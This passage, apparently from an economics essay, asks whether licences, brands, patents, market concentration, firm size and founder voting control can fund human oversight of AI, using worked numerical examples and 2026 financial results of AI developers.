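| Concentration | little | some | probably |
| Size | a little | a little | unclear, since large firms adopt AI first |
| Diversification and mergers | no | no | no |

Legal entry barriers and brands valued for human involvement come closest to passing all three tests, but neither passes without conditions.

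### Licences that require human control

A limit on licences keeps newcomers out, but five licensed ferry companies can still undercut each other. In the Cournot model with linear demand, one of five firms recovers only a sixth of a cost that it alone bears, while all five recover five sixths of a cost that every firm bears. A licence therefore protects human control much better if the government requires licence holders to keep humans in control.

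High profits make such a condition easier to enforce, because a company that loses its licence also loses those profits. Suppose a ferry company earns $4 million a year above the norm after paying for human control, and could save $1 million a year by secretly dropping it. At a discount rate of 10%, the licence is worth $40 million, so cheating pays only if the yearly risk of losing the licence is below 2.5%. If the company earned only $500,000 a year above the norm, the licence would be worth $5 million, and cheating would pay if the risk were below 20%. This assumes that the regulator would revoke the licence, which it may hesitate to do if an island depends on the ferry.

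A firm in a closed industry may not need abnormal profit to pay for human reviewers. Where a regulator sets prices to cover costs, the firm can recover the reviewers' salaries in full if the regulator accepts that expense as necessary.

AI is more likely to give customers a way around licensed firms than to end licensing. For example, a rule that only licensed advisers may prepare tax returns for a fee doesn't stop people from asking a general-purpose AI system for help. Licensed firms may also lobby to keep the licence but drop any condition that humans stay in control.

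### Brands that customers value for human involvement

Customers who want a person involved may pay for it, but usually only for their own case. Suppose an accounting firm has 10,000 clients who each pay $2,000, of which $400 is profit. Having a person check the AI's work costs $100 per client. Half of the clients would pay $200 extra for the check, and the other half would leave if the price rose. All of them would stay if the firm kept the price at $2,000 and offered no check.

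| What the firm does | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Checks nobody's accounts | $4.0 million |
| Checks everyone's at the old price | $3.0 million |
| Checks everyone's and charges everyone $200 more | $2.5 million |
| Offers the check as a $200 option | $4.5 million |

The firm earns the most by selling the check as an option, which leaves half of the accounts unchecked. That may suit the clients, but not a bank that relies on those accounts when it lends. If the firm checked every account at the old price, it would earn $1.5 million a year less than by selling the check as an option, and it would need another source of profit to cover the difference.

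A promise to check everything could pay for itself if it made the firm's name more valuable to all its clients, for example because banks trust accounts that carry that name. A well-known firm also has more to lose from breaking the promise, which partly addresses the problem that customers can't see whether a reviewer read what she approved.

The evidence that customer loyalty lasts is fairly good. It includes the New York Fed's findings on persistent demand and Edeling and Himme's findings on brands, but neither study covered brands built on human involvement.

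AI could strengthen such brands if human attention becomes more attractive as it becomes scarcer. But if customers pay for human checks mainly to avoid errors, better AI makes those checks worth less. When an error costs a client $5,000, a perfect check is worth $50 if the AI errs in 1% of cases and only $5 if it errs in 0.1%. A firm is therefore safer if its customers value being able to talk to a responsible person than if they only want the right answer.

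### Patents, research and ordinary advertising

A patent covers one invention, so rivals can still look for other ways to do the same job. If AI systems help them find a different drug for the same disease, the patent protects less profit even though its legal terms haven't changed. A patent best protects a firm with a costly review process when the invention has no practical substitute, because customers can't switch to a rival's product.

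Research spending is weaker protection. Wiberg found that firms earned slightly more after spending more on research, but their rivals also had to pay for slow human research. If AI makes research cheaper for everyone, a rival can catch up for less. The same may be true of ordinary advertising, since AI makes campaigns cheaper to produce but doesn't create more customers to win. No study has yet measured how cheaper research or advertising from AI affects the persistence of profits.

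### Would fewer rivals mean less automation?

Having few rivals might protect human work by giving a firm less reason to automate. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm with fewer rivals bears a larger share of the sales lost when it dismisses workers.

In the earlier example, AI does a $40 task for $12 and saves the firm $28. The dismissed worker replaces 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and has $28 less to spend. If workers spend half their income on the industry's product, the industry loses $14 of sales. With n equal firms, the firm that dismissed the worker bears only 14/n dollars of that loss.

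As before, fitting AI into the next task costs $40 times the share already automated, so the firm stops when

40 × share automated = 28 − 14/n

The general formula is

share automated = (s − v/n)/k

where s ($28) and k ($40) mean the same as before, and v is the industry's lost sales per automated task. Lost sales are the wage multiplied by the share of it that the worker doesn't replace and by the share of income that workers spend on the product.

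The ratio of AI cost to wage and the first set of spending figures below are the paper's illustrative values. The last column differs only in the share of income that workers spend on the industry's product.

| Firms in the market | Share automated if workers spend 50% on the product | Share automated if workers spend 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 69.9% |
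| Very many | 70.0% | 70.0% |

With the illustrative values, automation is 25% lower in a market with two firms than in one with very many, and 50% lower under monopoly. If workers spend 2% of their income on the product, automation is only about 2% lower under monopoly than with very many firms.

The lower figure is more realistic for most industries, because workers usually spend little on what their own industry makes. Few steelworkers buy steel, for example. Workers do spend half or more of their income in the economy as a whole, but n is then the number of firms in the whole economy, and even the largest firm bears only a small part of the lost sales. The effect could be large only where one employer sells its workers much of what they buy, as in an old company town. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a bigger problem, since layoffs in one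 reduce sales in all the others. That is a good argument that firms automate too much, but it does not give any single firm a stronger reason to automate less.

Better tools would weaken the restraint further. If k fell from $40 to $14, even the monopolist whose workers spend half their income on its product would automate every task.

Having fewer rivals may matter more when AI also produces more than a person. In an extension of the model, a firm that automates more than its rivals produces more and takes sales from them, but a monopolist has no rivals to take sales from. Suppose AI does 25% more work per task, a task brings in $60 when a person does it, and workers spend nothing on the product. The model gives 70% automation for a monopolist, 85% with two firms and 100% with very many. This gap doesn't depend on what workers buy, but it is probably too large because the model fixes total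 spending on the product, whereas a real monopolist that produced more could also win customers from other industries.

Even a large gap in jobs wouldn't show a difference in human control. One firm may automate a third of its tasks and have nobody who can stop the systems that do them, while another may automate 95% and keep a small team that can halt everything. A monopolist also doesn't necessarily bear more of the harm from unchecked AI, and may bear less, since its dissatisfied customers can't leave.

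Concentration is also unlikely to help rivals jointly keep humans in control. Chamberlin's argument for high prices in concentrated industries depends on each firm noticing when another cuts its price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that rivals can't observe how much a firm automates, and they would find it at least as hard to observe how carefully its reviewers read. A few large firms might therefore keep prices high for years while each quietly dropped its human checks.

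### Market share and concentration as AI spreads

Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, studied whether industries that took up AI faster also became more concentrated. They measured AI use by the share of online job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and combined this with the accounts of listed US companies in almost 90 industries. The table shows the changes that accompanied a rise in that share one standard deviation above average.

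| | 2010–18 | 2019–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of industry sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points, not significant |
| Markup (price relative to production cost) | +5%, weakly significant | +4% |

The drop in the first row is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figures are correlations, and some industries may have become more concentrated for reasons that also led them to hire AI specialists.

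To explain the change, Firooz and colleagues built a model in which a firm pays a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms adopt first because they can spread that cost over more sales. When AI gets cheaper, large firms use more of it and gain market share, but smaller firms also begin to adopt it and win some of that share back. Concentration rises until about 15% of firms use AI and then falls. About 18% of US businesses were using it by early 2026, so the model predicts that concentration will now fall.

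The turning point is only a rough guide. The calibrated model's adoption rate of 15.2% is almost exactly at the peak, but two surveys that Firooz and colleagues cite found rates of 70% or more, which would put firms far past it. Firooz and colleagues also measure concentration by the share of the largest 10% of firms. In an industry with 2,600 firms, that is 260 companies, and their combined share could fall while the four largest kept theirs.

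If the prediction is right, a market leader shouldn't count on its current share to pay for human control over the next twenty years. The leader may remain the largest firm, but smaller rivals will have many of the same tools. Falling concentration would also make the cost harder to pass on to customers if one firm kept humans in control voluntarily, but easier if the law required every firm to do so. If an industry went from four equal firms to six, a firm acting alone would recover 14 cents of each extra dollar of cost instead of 20, while firms that all bore the cost would recover 86 cents instead of 80.

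The result for markups is more encouraging. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $80 to make, a markup of 25%. AI lowers the cost to $70, and competition brings the price down to $91, so the markup rises to 30%. If the firm then spends $3 per unit on reviewers, its markup falls back to about 25%. The gain from AI would have covered the cost of human control, even in a firm that had no excess profit before.

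Whether this happens depends on why more firms use AI. In the model, the average markup keeps rising if AI spreads because it gets cheaper. If AI spreads because it gets easier to adopt, the average rises at first and then falls, as smaller firms with thinner margins gain customers. Firooz and colleagues think AI has spread mainly because it got cheaper so far, since markups rose with AI use in both periods.

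However, a higher markup doesn't necessarily mean a higher profit, because the markup is calculated from sales and the cost of goods sold, which excludes much of a firm's overheads. If a company replaces production workers with software and records the software as an overhead, its markup rises even if its profit doesn't.

### Large firms adopt AI first

Businesses that used AI in early 2026 made up 18% of all businesses but employed 32% of workers, so the average adopter had about twice as many workers as the average non-adopter. Large firms are the most able to pay for human control, but they also have more AI systems to control and get them sooner, while people are still learning how to supervise them.

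A firm can use AI early and still keep humans in control, and size can make that control cheaper per case. Suppose training, testing and a reliable way to stop the systems cost a fixed $3 million a year, and checking costs another 20 cents per case. A firm with 50 million cases a year pays 26 cents for each, while one with 500,000 pays $6.20. The large firm's advantage comes entirely from spreading the fixed cost over more cases. If most of the cost is reviewers' time, the large firm pays nearly as much per case as the small one. The advantage could also disappear if other companies sold ready-made checking tools, since small firms could then share the fixed cost.

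Large firms have more data of their own, which might keep them ahead even after every firm has adopted AI. In Firooz and colleagues' model, concentration still rises and then falls when firms can improve their AI with their own data, so this advantage doesn't stop smaller firms from catching up.

Diversified companies get less benefit from size. A person who can check insurance claims can't usually check bridge designs, so each business needs its own reviewers. A profitable division can pay for human control in a poor one, but the head office then has to justify that subsidy every year when it could close or sell the poor division instead. A company that grows by acquisition has the same problem, and it also has to learn how each new business's systems work.

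### AI developers as a test case

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems are large, spend heavily on research and have few close rivals, yet their results for the third quarter of 2026 do not show lasting profit. If these characteristics reliably brought such profit, the companies could easily pay people to supervise their own AI agents.

Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI had quarterly revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

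Anthropic's loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have earned about $1.4 billion, or 8% of its revenue. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue even on an adjusted basis, down from $1.50 one quarter earlier.

Rivalry helps explain why these firms earn so little even though there are so few of them. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, slightly more than its operating loss. The lower prices may have increased use, so Anthropic wouldn't necessarily have broken even without them. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively. This fits Mueller's explanation for low profits in concentrated industries, though these firms compete on price as well as research.

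Part of the losses may be an accounting effect, because accounts understate profit while a research budget is growing fast. The understatement is probably modest here, since a model that a competitor overtakes within months leaves little of lasting value. Two quarters are far too few to estimate a long-run profit level. Some of these companies may settle well above the norm once the industry matures, but for now they have no lasting profit to draw on.

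Anthropic and OpenAI do have investors' money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had delayed its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

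A billion dollars a year for human control looks small next to these sums. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, about four times its September funds and the money from its listing combined. A firm can use capital to pay for human control before it makes a profit, but only while investors expect a profit and let managers spend the money this way.

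### Votes instead of profit

Founders who control most of the votes don't need investors to agree. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic's seven co-founders kept that power. A company they own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The share has no claim on profits, and issuing new stock can't dilute its voting power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust separately elects a majority of the board.

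Anthropic prepared supervoting power for its founders to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests with its mission of developing AI responsibly, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. These arrangements address the premise that the people in charge choose to accept lower profit to keep humans in control, because public shareholders can't vote out the founders or the trust's directors for making that choice.

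The founders would also bear little of the cost. Judging from Lichtenberg's figures, they own about 10% of the company together, so $100 million spent on human control would cost them about $10 million. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. After that, they would own about 2% and bear about $2 million of the cost, but would still hold 50.1% of the vote.

That independence would also let the founders drop human control if they decided it was unnecessary. Public shareholders who disagreed couldn't stop them, though the board might. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes are cast in proportion to the public's votes, so a dispute about an expensive safeguard could return the decision to the investors. The share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

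Voting control doesn't bring in money either. A founder with a majority of the votes can't make customers accept a higher price, and a company that can't pay its suppliers has to cut something no matter who elects its directors. Founder control is therefore most useful in a firm that can already afford to keep humans in control, where it removes the pressure to spend the money on something more profitable.

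Such arrangements have become more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed their shares in the United States had more than one class of stock, up from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies that listed this way since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders of the most promising companies are probably best placed to insist on extra votes, so this doesn't show that the votes improved performance. But it suggests that investors will buy shares in a company they can't control if they expect it to grow.
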